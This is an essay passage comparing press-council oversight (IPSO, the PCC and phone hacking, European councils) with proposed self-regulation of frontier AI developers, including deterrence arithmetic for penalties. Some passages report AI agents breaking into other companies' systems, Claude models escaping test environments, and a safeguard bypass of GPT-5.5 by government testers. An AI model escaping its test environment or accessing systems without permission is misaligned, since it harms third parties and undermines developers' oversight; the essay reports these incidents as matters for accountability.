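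She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, explain their methods and submit their own work to outside review. Their reports would have to state what they left out. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable. He calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he too thinks it leaves questions open.

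Companies also pay their own financial auditors, so the practice is not absurd. After Enron, however, Congress required that a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hire a listed company's auditor. It also barred the auditor from selling the company certain other services, such as designing the accounting systems it will audit. Congress funded the board that inspects audit firms through a compulsory levy on listed companies and had the SEC approve the board's budget. The industry still pays, but it cannot withhold the money from an inspector it dislikes. The Joint Commitment has so far adopted the audit without these protections.

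An evaluator can also refuse payment from the companies it evaluates. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. This policy helps protect METR's conclusions, but it does less to protect its ability to keep testing a company's models, because a company that disliked the conclusions could stop giving it access.

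Another solution would be a pool into which each company pays a fixed fee. Someone else would assign the auditors, so no auditor could win work by being lenient. The Standards Authority could run such a pool. Rivals might be glad to see one another examined properly, but they might equally all prefer an easy audit, so a pool run by the companies would need outsiders, perhaps chosen in the Swedish way, to assign the auditors.

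The accord calls the board committees independent, but shareholders normally elect directors, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. He could replace a director who pressed too hard about a model. Anthropic had a stronger arrangement before the accord. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company had gained the right to elect a majority of its directors. The Joint Commitment doesn't require other companies to do the same.

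When the six companies hire their auditors, the contracts would be more informative than the auditors' names, because a contract would show whether an auditor can choose what to test, publish a finding the company disputes, and keep the job afterwards.

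## What public complaints reveal and what they miss

Press councils depend mostly on readers to report faults, so IPSO's critics and defenders both argue from its complaints figures. They reach opposite conclusions.

### IPSO's figures

In May 2026 the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* gave these totals:

| Year | Complaints recorded | Investigated | Upheld | Upheld, as a share of those recorded |
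|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 | 0.7% |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 | 0.8% |

IPSO counted 555 investigations in 2025, including 191 complaints that it recorded as "not lead". When several people complain about the same article, IPSO picks one complaint to pursue, and in earlier years it did not count the others as investigated. On the old basis, investigations rose from 307 to 364, returning to their 2023 level.

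Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* breaks the investigations down further. Apart from the 191, IPSO upheld 53 complaints, rejected 62 and recorded 193 as resolved with the complainant, while complainants dropped the other 56. So when the Complaints Committee ruled, the complainant won 46 per cent of the time. Both this figure and the 0.8 per cent are correct, so IPSO's defenders and critics can each quote an accurate number.

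IPSO prefers a third figure, that 68 per cent of investigations (246 out of 364) ended favourably for the complainant, which it reaches by adding resolved complaints to upheld ones. The panel replied that these 246 are less than 4 per cent of all complaints recorded. IPSO also assumes that everyone who settled was content. *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026), written for the campaign group Hacked Off, argues that many complainants are worn out and take whatever the newspaper offers.

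Settlements can also hide breaches. The Leveson Inquiry's *The Press Complaints Commission and its Effectiveness* quotes an internal memo in which the PCC's director counted 142 breaches in 2009 at two newspaper groups. The PCC's published statistics suggested far fewer because they did not count settled complaints as breaches. Some of IPSO's 193 resolved complaints may also have involved breaches, but the number is unknown because IPSO did not rule on them.

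### Why so few complaints succeed

In 2024 IPSO turned away or closed 6,217 complaints without an investigation. Some concerned publishers that do not belong to IPSO (185), arrived too late (140) or objected to an article's taste (26), which the code does not cover. Complainants did not pursue another 804. IPSO turned away the largest group, 3,840, because it thought they showed no possible breach of the code. IPSO's chart labels all 6,217 "not in remit", which is misleading because deciding that an article could not have broken the code is a judgment about the article.

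That first judgment ends far more complaints than the committee sees, and IPSO does not publish the reasons for it. The best check would be for outsiders to judge a random sample of the 3,840 complaints again.

Repeated complaints distort the rate even more. In 2022 IPSO received 38,658 complaints, of which about 25,100 concerned one column in *The Sun* about the Duchess of Sussex. IPSO ruled against the paper, which was largely what those readers wanted, but their complaints still made the year's success rate look very low. In May 2026 IPSO received nearly 25,000 more about coverage of Misan Harriman, chair of London's Southbank Centre. They came through a website that writes complaint letters for its users. *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that IPSO suspects AI wrote many of them. If 2026 otherwise matched 2025,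 these letters alone would cut the success rate from 0.8 per cent to under 0.2 per cent.

The Press Recognition Panel's *A Review of IPSO's Complaints Process and Related Issues* (2024) excluded third-party complaints and those clearly outside IPSO's scope from its figures for 2018 to 2022. IPSO investigated 3.82 per cent of the remaining complaints and upheld 0.56 per cent. Obviously misdirected complaints therefore do not explain the low rate, though weak and repeated ones might.

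### Who may complain

More than 1,000 people complained in 2024 about a story in *The Sun* headlined "Family's tributes to sword lad, 14". IPSO investigated none of the complaints because nobody had complained on the family's behalf or with its permission. IPSO lets anyone complain about a significant inaccuracy, Johnson explains in *Understanding third-party complaints*, but for privacy, harassment, grief or discrimination it requires the consent of the person concerned, unless the breach is significant and a group representing those affected complains. Two organisations that campaign for women and girls used this exception to bring the successful complaint about coverage of the Duchess of Sussex.

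The consent rule is humane, since a bereaved family may not want strangers to start an inquiry into its grief. But it also means an article about someone too distressed to complain may go unexamined.

Koene found that more than half of the councils she studied, including those in Germany, France and Finland, let anyone complain about anything in their codes. The others worry about activists and "hobby complainants" overwhelming members who are often unpaid. The French council charges individuals €50 from their third complaint in a year. Flanders, Estonia and the Netherlands also accept complaints from organisations that represent a collective interest. The Harriman letters suggest that the volume of complaints is now a more serious worry, because software can write a thousand different complaints as easily as one.

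Many people with a good complaint never reach a press council. Koene reports that the public confuses councils with journalists' associations, and even with the departments that handle late newspaper deliveries. Tim Toulmin, a former director of the Press Complaints Commission, told the Leveson Inquiry that it had upset him to meet people the commission could have helped but who had never heard of it. Newspapers could have told their readers about the commission at little cost.

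Steel, Conboy and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of evidence to the press regulator IMPRESS*, link greater public awareness of press councils with greater trust, especially in Finland and Norway. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with journalists, and it can't show whether awareness builds trust or a trusted press is more willing to advertise its regulator.

### Looking without waiting for a complaint

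Councils could make up for missing complaints by opening cases themselves, as Sweden's media ombudsman can. In Denmark, a committee recommended that the government appoint a similar ombudsman, who could also act as a prosecutor, and critics quickly attacked the idea. The Dutch council may open a case itself only if the issue raises a general question of principle. Koene advises caution about councils opening their own cases, because a council that chooses its cases can look biased to the publishers it depends on.

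IPSO has looked into a publisher's conduct without opening a standards investigation. In 2024 the *Jewish Chronicle* published articles by a freelance journalist about the war in Gaza, which it later removed and apologised for. According to Press Gazette, IPSO examined the matter, worked closely with the paper in early 2025 and was satisfied with its response.

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) searches much harder for problems, although a levy on advertising funds it. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes an automated system that processed 60 million advertisements during the year, checking areas such as cosmetic surgery, weight-loss injections and climate claims. Advertisers changed or withdrew 22,383 advertisements because of the ASA's work.

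The ASA's complaints figures alone would give a very different impression. It dealt with 40,119 complaints in 2025 and formally upheld 404, or 1 per cent, which is close to IPSO's rate. Another 3,062 led to some action after an informal investigation. The similar uphold rates are therefore weak evidence of how hard either body looks for breaches.

An industry-funded regulator can evidently look for violations itself if it wants to. But the Advertising Standards Authority has an easier job than a press council, because advertisements have to be public to work. Software can find a forbidden claim about a weight-loss injection, but it cannot tell from a news story that the reporter got it by listening to someone's voicemail.

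### How the PCC missed phone hacking

Victims of phone hacking seldom knew that reporters or private investigators had listened to their messages, and the resulting stories did not mention the source. In 2003 the PCC told a parliamentary committee that it had learned of only one case of phone eavesdropping since banning the practice ten years earlier. It offered this as proof that the code had changed newspapers' behaviour. The High Court later found that reporters at the *Sunday Mirror* had been hacking phones during those years.

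The first case came to light because Prince William's staff noticed something odd about their voicemail and went to the police. In August 2006 detectives arrested Clive Goodman, the royal correspondent of the *News of the World*, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator who worked for the paper. Both went to prison the following January, and the editor, Andy Coulson, resigned.

The PCC then wrote to the new editor, Colin Myler. The Leveson Inquiry pointed out that he had been in the job for only a few weeks and had come from New York. The PCC asked him how the paper would prevent phone hacking from happening again, but not whether anyone else there had done it, although the judge who sentenced the two men had referred to Mulcaire's dealings with "others" at the paper. Myler replied that only one journalist had been involved. The PCC never questioned Coulson, reasoning that an editor who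 had resigned was outside its jurisdiction, though Lord Justice Leveson could see nothing to stop it from asking him anyway.

In July 2009 Nick Davies reported in the *Guardian* that the publisher of the *News of the World* had paid more than £1 million to settle legal claims that threatened to expose more hacking. The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) looked again and published its conclusions that November (*PCC report on phone message tapping allegations published*, 2009). It had found no evidence that the *News of the World* had materially misled it or that hacking was continuing, and no new evidence against anyone except Goodman and Mulcaire. It said it could not test the *Guardian*'s anonymous sources, and that people with first-hand knowledge had contradicted them on the record. It added that the stories "did not quite live up to the dramatic billing", a remark that Press Gazette quoted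 the next day.

That way of weighing evidence will nearly always clear a company whose misconduct is secret. A reporter who publicly confirms the misconduct under their own name risks losing a career or going to prison, while an executive can safely deny it under theirs. The PCC could have said that it could not find out what had happened. Leveson thought it should have been far more non-committal, and that its two reports had given "false comfort to policy-makers and the public".

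Baroness Buscombe, who chaired the PCC in 2009, told the inquiry that the publisher had misled her and that she had felt "hands-tied by merely being able to ask questions" (Inforrm, 2012). She also said that the PCC could not make editors testify under oath (Index on Censorship, *Buscombe "regrets" PCC phone hacking report*). Toulmin conceded that the PCC should have been seen to question Coulson and that dismissing the *Guardian*'s evidence was a major mistake (Cooper, 2012, *PCC witnesses face criticism at Leveson Inquiry*).

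Lack of power is only part of the explanation, because some of the PCC's members had relevant information. Prospect's *Phone-hacking revelations* (2024) sets out what they knew. The magazine's editor, Alan Rusbridger, ran the *Guardian* at the time, but much of the article rests on court findings and police records. In October 2006 detectives told the publisher of the *Mail on Sunday* that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of five of its journalists. Peter Wright, who edited the *Mail on Sunday*, sat on the PCC when it published its 2009 report. He later said he had assumed this hacking was among the offences for which Goodman and Mulcaire had already gone to prison.

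Tina Weaver, the editor of the *Sunday Mirror*, was also a member in 2009. In 2015 a High Court judge found that she had herself been involved in hacking, though prosecutors decided there was too little evidence to charge her. Editors sit on press councils because they know the trade, but the report did not include what these two knew.

Legal powers did not guarantee success either. The police had held Mulcaire's papers since 2006 but declined to reopen the case in 2009. Peck (2012), in *Leveson Inquiry round up of Module Two the press and the police*, records that Sir Paul Stephenson, who led London's police at the time, admitted that the force had developed a fixed mindset.

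Journalists and victims' lawyers exposed the scale of the hacking. Davies kept reporting, a former *News of the World* reporter spoke to the *New York Times* in 2010, and victims who sued obtained documents through the courts. In April 2011 the publisher conceded that its internal inquiries had not been good enough. Three months later the *Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The publisher closed the paper, and the PCC withdrew its 2009 report.

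The PCC had also failed to follow up an earlier warning. In November 2003 Richard Thomas, the Information Commissioner, who enforced data protection law, told the PCC's chairman, Sir Christopher Meyer, that newspapers were buying private information that investigators had obtained illegally. Meyer wanted to know which journalists were responsible, but Thomas would not give him details. After 16 months the PCC issued three pages of guidance that did not mention the prosecutions. In 2006 Thomas published a table showing which newspapers had been the biggest customers, but the PCC still did not call in any editors. Leveson doubted that more evidence would have made a difference, perhaps because no victim had complained.

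### What complaints about AI would catch

Complaints would be most useful for faults that users can see, such as a chatbot's dangerous medical advice. But each user sees only their own conversations, whereas thousands of readers see the same article. If people held a billion conversations a day, a fault that appeared once in a million conversations would occur 1,000 times a day, yet look like a one-off to each user affected. The company could find the pattern in its logs, but a complaints body could find it only if enough of those users recognised the fault and complained.

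| Fault | Who could notice it first | Would a public complaint reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives dangerous advice | The user | Often, if the user realises that the advice was bad |
| A model behaves differently from the company's published description | Outside researchers | Yes, if outsiders may complain |
| The company skips a safety test it promised to run | Its staff, or an auditor | Only if someone leaks it |
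| A model misbehaves in training or internal use | Its staff | Only if the harm reaches someone outside |
| A thief copies the model's weights | The company's security team | Probably not |

IPSO's approach to accuracy complaints could work for the second row. IPSO accepts these complaints from anyone, because a reader can compare a published claim with the facts without having been personally affected. AI companies publish many claims about their tests and safeguards, and researchers could challenge those in the same way. A rule that only people directly affected may complain would exclude these researchers. It would also work badly for catastrophic risks, where the aim is to act before anyone is harmed.

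The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 belongs mostly in the fourth row. Because the agents broke into another company's systems, someone outside OpenAI had at least a chance to notice. If the agents had misbehaved only on OpenAI's own computers, there would have been no outside victim to complain.

The events that reportedly led up to the incident were harder to see. Duball summarises a *New York Times* article of 29 September, based on company emails, which reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months earlier. Executives had reportedly wanted faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. The public learned this more than two months after the incident, because the newspaper had seen the emails. A complaints body could have taken up the break-in if Hugging Face had complained, but would have had to ask OpenAI whether anyone had warned of it. The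 PCC was in much the same position when it wrote to Myler.

A lawsuit might reveal more, because claimants in American courts can usually demand internal documents. A legal advocacy group and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI over the incident under California's computer crime law. Lawsuits also helped expose phone hacking, but the *News of the World*'s publisher first tried to keep the matter quiet by settling, and an AI company could do the same.

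### Employees and outside testers

An employee is the most likely person to reveal that a company skipped a test or that managers ignored a warning. California's SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents and protects employees who work on severe risks from retaliation if they report a danger. It also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. These rules would help someone who wanted to warn the directors or the state's attorney general, but they don't give a private standards body the right to receive the same warning.

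The planned Standards Authority could require its members to let staff speak to it in confidence. IPSO already runs a hotline for journalists whose editors press them to break the code. But tips are of little use to a body that cannot check them, as the PCC could not in 2009. If the authority ran a hotline for AI employees, it would therefore also need the right to see emails, test results and logs, so that it could check a tip without naming the person who gave it.

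Outside testers can find faults without waiting for a victim or an informant to come forward. The British government's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its public launch. A standards body could also copy the ASA and have software question every public chatbot around the clock. It could do this through ordinary accounts, without special permission from the companies, and would probably find many faults that users had never reported.

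The same software could not reach a model that a company uses only internally. Testers depend on the company for access to such a model, and the company may give them a different version from the one its staff use, or limit their access to a few days. If they find nothing wrong, they should say which models and records they saw and for how long.

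## Penalties, refusals to join and walkouts

When a press council finds that a newspaper broke its code, its only penalty is usually to tell the newspaper to print the ruling. Most of the people Koene consulted thought a council should have no other penalty, because harsher ones could lead editors to censor themselves. Councils in a few countries do have harsher penalties.

| Council | Penalty for breaking the code | If the publisher refuses |
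|---|---|---|
| Most European councils | Printing the ruling | The council can publicise the refusal but can seldom do more |
| Germany | Printing a public reprimand | The same, though publishers have promised in writing to print reprimands |
| Ireland | Printing the full ruling | The publisher breaks its membership terms and weakens its position in a libel case |
| Sweden | Printing the ruling and paying a fee | The council has no legal means of forcing it |
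| Britain (IPSO) | Printing a correction or ruling where IPSO directs; after a standards investigation, a fine of up to £1 million | IPSO can go to court over its contract |
| Denmark | Printing the ruling | A court can fine the editor or impose up to four months in prison |

In Sweden, a large publication that loses a case pays a fee of around 30,000 kronor (roughly $3,000), which helps fund the system. The fee is closer to court costs than to a fine, and is too small to deter an editor from running a profitable story.

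Denmark's prison sentence, which makes it look like the strictest country, is for disobeying the press council rather than for breaking its code. An editor who wrongly exposes someone's private life only has to print the council's ruling. The threat of prison did not secure full compliance. Oxford University's *'More carrot, less stick' needed to regulate the press*, which summarises Lara Fielden's 2012 study, mentions that a parliamentary inquiry into weak compliance had just begun in Denmark.

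IPSO decides how prominent a correction must be, but it cannot make a publisher apologise, as the Press Recognition Panel points out. In 2025 IPSO upheld a complaint from the family of John Chapman, a British aid worker, after a reporter from *The Sun* went to his parents' home for a comment and told them about a fatal airstrike in Gaza (Press Gazette). IPSO could make the paper publish the ruling, but not apologise to them.

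The rules for printing a ruling also affect how well it works as a penalty. Koene reports that several councils, including those in Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden, restrict what a publisher may add to a ruling, because a sarcastic comment beside it would undo much of its effect.

### Is publicity penalty enough?

Press councils are often called toothless tigers. Koene reports that Manfred Protze, a spokesman for the German council, argues that a council is not a predator, and that if anyone is the tiger, it is the member of the public who has caught a newspaper doing something wrong. Protze also thinks a German reprimand has some force.

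Koene's respondents made the more practical argument that journalists hate facing a complaint more than outsiders realize. Editors have to review their work to answer it, newsrooms often discuss it afterwards, and most publishers print the ruling when the council asks. In Estonia, some large media companies list the council's cases in their annual reviews, which matters because everyone in the trade there knows everyone else.

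This is plausible for a journalist who cares what other journalists think, but less so for a newspaper whose readers enjoy its contempt for such opinions. The evidence comes mostly from people who work in or near the councils.

Germany is the hardest case for the argument. Its press council stopped work for several years in the early 1980s after a dispute over newspapers' refusal to print reprimands. It resumed in 1985 after publishers pledged to print them. Yet Oxford University reports that by 2012 publications were again challenging the council and refusing to print its decisions. Koene notes that people still disagree about whether reprimands have any effect on *Bild*, the country's biggest tabloid.

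A penalty that the offender has to carry out falls mainly on publishers that already respect the council. A paper that refuses to print its reprimand avoids embarrassment in front of its own readers, and only rival papers can then embarrass it, if they are willing to start a quarrel by publicizing the reprimand.

### IPSO's power to fine

In 2014, IPSO got the power to fine that the Press Complaints Commission had lacked, which was supposed to solve this problem in Britain. IPSO has never fined a publisher, and it has never opened a standards investigation, which it must do before it can impose a fine.

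The *Jewish Chronicle* is the best test of whether IPSO should have opened a standards investigation. In September 2024 the paper removed nine articles about the war in Gaza, a subject where errors matter a great deal, after Israeli journalists questioned the freelance writer's claims and his account of his own career. Several well-known columnists resigned in protest. In 2021, several people who had won libel settlements or IPSO rulings against the paper had asked for a standards investigation, but IPSO did not open one.

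According to Press Gazette's account of the annual report, IPSO was satisfied because the paper had responded decisively, removing the articles quickly and apologising. IPSO's board issued a statement in April 2025 about its approach to standards at the paper, and IPSO took no further action.

These are good reasons for leniency. Most regulators treat a company better if it admits fault, and a publisher that expected a fine either way might defend a bad story for longer. But these reasons all concern what the paper did after outsiders had exposed the problem, and don't explain how nine articles got past its editors. IPSO may have learned how during its months of private contact with the paper, but a standards investigation would have produced formal findings.

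Accounts of the threshold for an IPSO investigation differ. Press Gazette describes it as a serious "and/or" systematic breach. Hacked Off, writing on Inforrm, says that breaches must be both serious and systemic, and that press executives raised the threshold to that level. If both are required, IPSO could argue that one freelance's work did not prove a fault in the whole paper, but if either is enough, it is hard to see why these articles did not meet the threshold.

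From 2023 to 2025 IPSO upheld 148 complaints and fined nobody. If each upheld complaint had carried a 2 per cent chance of a fine, the chance of seeing no fines would have been only about 5 per cent (0.98^148 ≈ 0.05). The true chance of a fine is therefore probably below 2 per cent, which would put the expected fine per upheld complaint below £20,000, even if every fine were the £1 million maximum. This estimate is crude, because most upheld complaints concern errors that no sensible regulator would punish with a fine. A scandal on the scale of phone hacking would surely carry a higher risk. Still, IPSO has fined nobody in twelve years, and publishers have no better evidence of how it would react.

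Phone hacking has cost the publisher of the *News of the World* more than £1 billion in damages and legal costs, a thousand times IPSO's maximum fine. Victims obtained that money through the courts.

### Publishers that left or never joined

In January 2011, Richard Desmond's company, which published the *Daily Express* and the *Daily Star*, stopped paying the levy that funded the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). The PCC then stopped handling complaints about the company's papers. Desmond later told the Leveson Inquiry that the PCC was useless. His papers carried on without the PCC until IPSO replaced it in 2014, then joined IPSO.

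The *Irish Daily Star*, which Desmond co-owned, stayed in the Irish Press Council throughout. Fielden put this down to the legal benefits of Irish membership. As a co-owner, Desmond may not have made the decision alone. Even so, an owner rarely belongs to one voluntary body while staying out of another, and the difference in benefits is the most obvious explanation.

The Australian Press Council lost a publisher when it tried to make leaving harder. In April 2012, while Ray Finkelstein's proposal for a statutory council was pending, it asked publishers to commit to several years of higher funding and to give four years' notice before leaving. Most agreed, but Seven West Media, which owns *The West Australian*, left and set up its own complaints body in Perth, made up of a retired judge as chair and two former state politicians.

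A notice period is clever because a publisher angry about one ruling must keep funding the council and answering to it for another four years. The rule does bind members who accept it. When Australia's journalists' union decided to leave in 2021, it had to give the full notice. But a voluntary body can introduce such a rule only with its members' consent, and asking for consent gives an unhappy member a good opportunity to leave.

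Sun Media, a Canadian newspaper chain owned by Québecor, left the Ontario Press Council in July 2011, complaining that the council's "politically correct" outlook was incompatible with the chain's tabloids. Québecor also fought the Quebec council in court. Fielden thought the voluntary approach was clearly not working in Canada, where councils were losing members that suffered no consequences for leaving. In 2015 the Ontario council and others merged into a new national body.

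*The New York Times* weakened the National News Council by refusing to join. An American foundation and other backers set up the council in 1973 to examine complaints against the country's main news organisations, and its only power was publicity. The newspaper's publisher, Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, announced that the paper would not take part or supply information, partly because he feared that a private council would encourage government regulation. The council could still publish opinions about the *Times*, but without the paper's evidence, and other editors could cite the refusal of the country's most prestigious newspaper as a reason to ignore the council. It closed in 1984, and the United States has had no national press council since.

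But staying out of IPSO is not a sign of low standards. The *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Independent* and the *Evening Standard* do not belong to it, according to Press Gazette. The *Guardian* did more than anyone to expose phone hacking. A newspaper with a strong reputation may not need the credit that membership brings. Readers therefore learn little about a British newspaper from whether it belongs to IPSO, which makes it easier for other newspapers to leave.

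Councils disagree about how to treat publishers outside the system. Some rule on complaints against them anyway, believing that the quality of the council's work will eventually persuade them to join. Others think a council looks weak when a paper ignores its ruling. Koene also heard the suggestion that councils invite journalists from repeat offenders to become members, which might work better than criticizing them from outside.

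### Denmark's voluntary council

Denmark's statutory press council replaced a voluntary one. Newspaper publishers and the journalists' association could not agree about the voluntary council, so it covered only a limited part of the media, and its members did not represent everyone with an interest. Koene concludes that it could not do its job satisfactorily. Parliament abolished it and created the present council, which began work in 1992.

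The American case suggests that a voluntary body's thin coverage of its industry leads to a statute only where a legislature is able and willing to pass one. The National News Council also lacked the industry's support, but its collapse led to no law, because Congress could hardly have passed one under the First Amendment.

### When a penalty deters

The record of fines, refusals and departures fits a simple piece of reasoning. Suppose that a company is deciding whether to break a rule, and call what it would gain *G*. The chance that the body finds out is *q*. If it does find out, the company can accept the penalty, which costs *S*, or leave the body, which costs *E*. It will choose the cheaper option, so a finding against it costs min(*S*, *E*), the smaller of the two. Because the body discovers only some breaches, the expected cost is *q* times that amount. The rule deters the company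 only if

*q* × min(*S*, *E*) ≥ *G*

In a hypothetical example, an AI developer could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a promised safety test and releasing a model early, and a standards body has a 20 per cent chance of finding out. Then min(*S*, *E*) must be at least $500 million ÷ 0.2, or $2.5 billion, so the penalty and the cost of leaving must each be at least that much.

| Chance of detection | Penalty | Cost of leaving | Expected cost of the breach | Does it deter a $500 million gain? |
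|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $3 billion | $3 billion | $600 million | Yes |
| 0.2 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $200 million | No |
| 0.2 | $100 million | $5 billion | $20 million | No |
| 0.5 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | Just |

In the second row, the body could raise its fine from $10 billion to $100 billion without changing the company's decision, because the company would leave rather than pay. Denmark is like the third row. Its publishers cannot leave, so the cost of leaving is in effect unlimited, but the penalty for a breach is only a printed ruling. Fielden suggested that the ultimate penalty should be suspension or expulsion from the council. Expulsion can never hurt a member more than leaving would, which is why she stressed making membership valuable.

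If a breach had a 20 per cent chance of being detected, IPSO's maximum fine of £1 million would deter breaches worth up to £200,000 to a publisher, provided that publishers believed IPSO would impose it. That could be enough to deter one intrusive story, but it could not have deterred a newspaper that depended on hacked voicemail for its scoops.

The formula leaves out bad publicity, which the councils care about. Publicity hurts a company whether it stays in the body or leaves, so its harm, *P*, should be added to the smaller of *S* and *E*. The condition becomes *q* × (*P* + min(*S*, *E*)) ≥ *G*. Protze and Koene's respondents are in effect claiming that *P* is large enough on its own. They could well be right about a newspaper, which may gain only a few thousand sales from a misleading headline. In the AI example, publicity alone would have to cost the developer $2.5 billion.

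A credible public finding might deter a company as large as OpenAI without any fine. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A fall of less than 0.2 per cent would cost its owners $2.5 billion, and share prices move by more than that on an ordinary afternoon. But investors also reward a company for releasing a better model first, which makes *G* larger too. Anthropic had already warned them in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks", so a finding that it skipped a test might not surprise them much.

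A contract could also keep members liable for earlier breaches after they leave, so that a company could not escape a penalty by resigning. Only *S* would then matter for those breaches. A body with the power to halt a release could rely less on deterrence, because it would deny the company the gain from that release. Both arrangements would require members to give up more than any AI company is known to have offered.

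None of this applies to a company that would keep the rule anyway, out of conviction or because its staff would resign if it broke the rule. Deterrence matters for other companies, and for this one too in a year when it is doing badly.

### Which AI companies signed which agreements

The table compares the companies' choices so far. Its column for the EU code of practice uses the August 2025 list of signatories.

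| Company | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founders |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Refused | Yes | Not expected at first |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | Not known |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined later | No | Yes | Not known |
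| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not known |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not known |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Its chief executive attacked the plan |
| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No | No | Not known |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | Not known |

Meta signed the three agreements that carry no penalty but refused the code connected to the AI Act, a law with large fines. This resembles Seven West's decision to leave the Australian council just as the commitments became more binding. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. That explanation has some merit, since refusing the code did not free Meta from the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four agreements, so a company's willingness to sign agreements without penalties does not prove that it would refuse one connected to penalties.

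### No penalty in the Joint Commitment

The accord of 29 September, which some reports call the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no penalty for breaking it and no membership to lose. *S* is therefore zero, and so is min(*S*, *E*), however much a company would lose by walking away. A company that breaks the accord faces only publicity and the ordinary law.

The companies that signed the accord promise to make sure that their models do not hack into systems in ways nobody intended. Three of them had disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had reported models that reached beyond their tests.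 It was honest of the companies to disclose these incidents, and sensible to put the problem in the accord. But the accord does not indicate what a company would have to do after another incident, beyond fixing the fault.

Discussing enforcement against people who use frontier models for harm, President Trump told reporters, "I believe we are going to nab them," and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act on a broken promise.

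The government can hurt an AI company, as the export controls on Anthropic showed. Such measures could serve as the missing penalty, but they deter a particular breach only to the extent that the breach makes them more likely. If a company could face export controls after keeping every promise, and could avoid them after breaking several by staying on good terms with the president, the threat gives it a reason to be careful about politics but little reason to be careful about testing.

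Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a signatory, called the accord only "a start", but David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took him to mean that the job was finished. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If Amodei's view prevails, those meetings would be a good place to add a penalty.

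### What the Standards Authority could charge for leaving

*S* is still unknown for the planned Standards Authority. How much a company would lose by leaving depends on what membership is worth, which depends partly on who else joins.

The early signs are mixed. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the White House's plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. Meta and many developers of open-source models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the Authority's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how the Authority could apply its standards to a company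 that had not joined.

So the three founders have been asked to find a consensus in an industry where two of the most powerful companies opposed the last attempt. The old Danish council had a similar weakness, since one side of the industry belonged to it but much of the other did not. Leaving the Authority will not look disgraceful if Meta, Nvidia and most of the open-source world are also outside it.

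The most promising source of value is the Authority's plan to certify auditors. If banks, insurers and government departments bought AI only from companies with a certified audit, a developer that left would lose those customers. The founders could also create a financial penalty directly. Each could put $2.5 billion into an account controlled by an independent trustee, and forfeit it for a serious breach or for resigning while the Authority was investigating one. That would set both *S* and *E* at the level the example requires, and the sum is small for companies worth more than $1 trillion. American courts are reluctant to enforce contract terms that exist only to punish, so lawyers would have to draft the agreement carefully. I know of no sign that the companies are considering anything like it.

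In the same summary, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted whether such bodies solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worry by creating a new organisation. A deposit would be a good answer to that doubt.

### Fines under the EU code

The European Union has come closest to having penalties that companies can't avoid by refusing to join a voluntary code or walking out of it. The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code, so they can escape a fine only by leaving the European market, which few large companies want to do.

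The maximum fine is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the 3 per cent maximum is $1.5 billion. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected cost is $300 million, which would not deter the $500 million breach in the example. The chance of detection would have to rise to one in three, or the turnover to about $83 billion.

Meta had a turnover of about $165 billion in 2024, most of it from advertising, so its maximum fine would be nearly $5 billion. A fine based on turnover is heaviest for companies that earn their money outside AI. A specialist AI company may have modest sales today and an enormous amount to gain from being first. By this arithmetic, the Act deters Meta, which refused the code, more than it deters a smaller specialist that signed it. For such a specialist, the European Commission's power to order a company to restrict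 a model or withdraw it from the European market matters more than the fine, because it would take away part of *G*.

### Developers outside every agreement

DeepSeek has signed none of the five agreements in the table, and neither have many other Chinese developers. *S* and *E* are both zero for a company that has joined no voluntary body, so such bodies can deter it only through publicity.

Outsiders also weaken the rules for members. If a rival outside the Standards Authority is about to release a comparable model, a member that delays its own release to finish testing loses more customers. Editors who ignored the PCC had much the same excuse. Suppose competition from the rival doubles the gain from skipping the test, from $500 million to $1 billion. The penalty and the cost of leaving would then both have to reach $5 billion.

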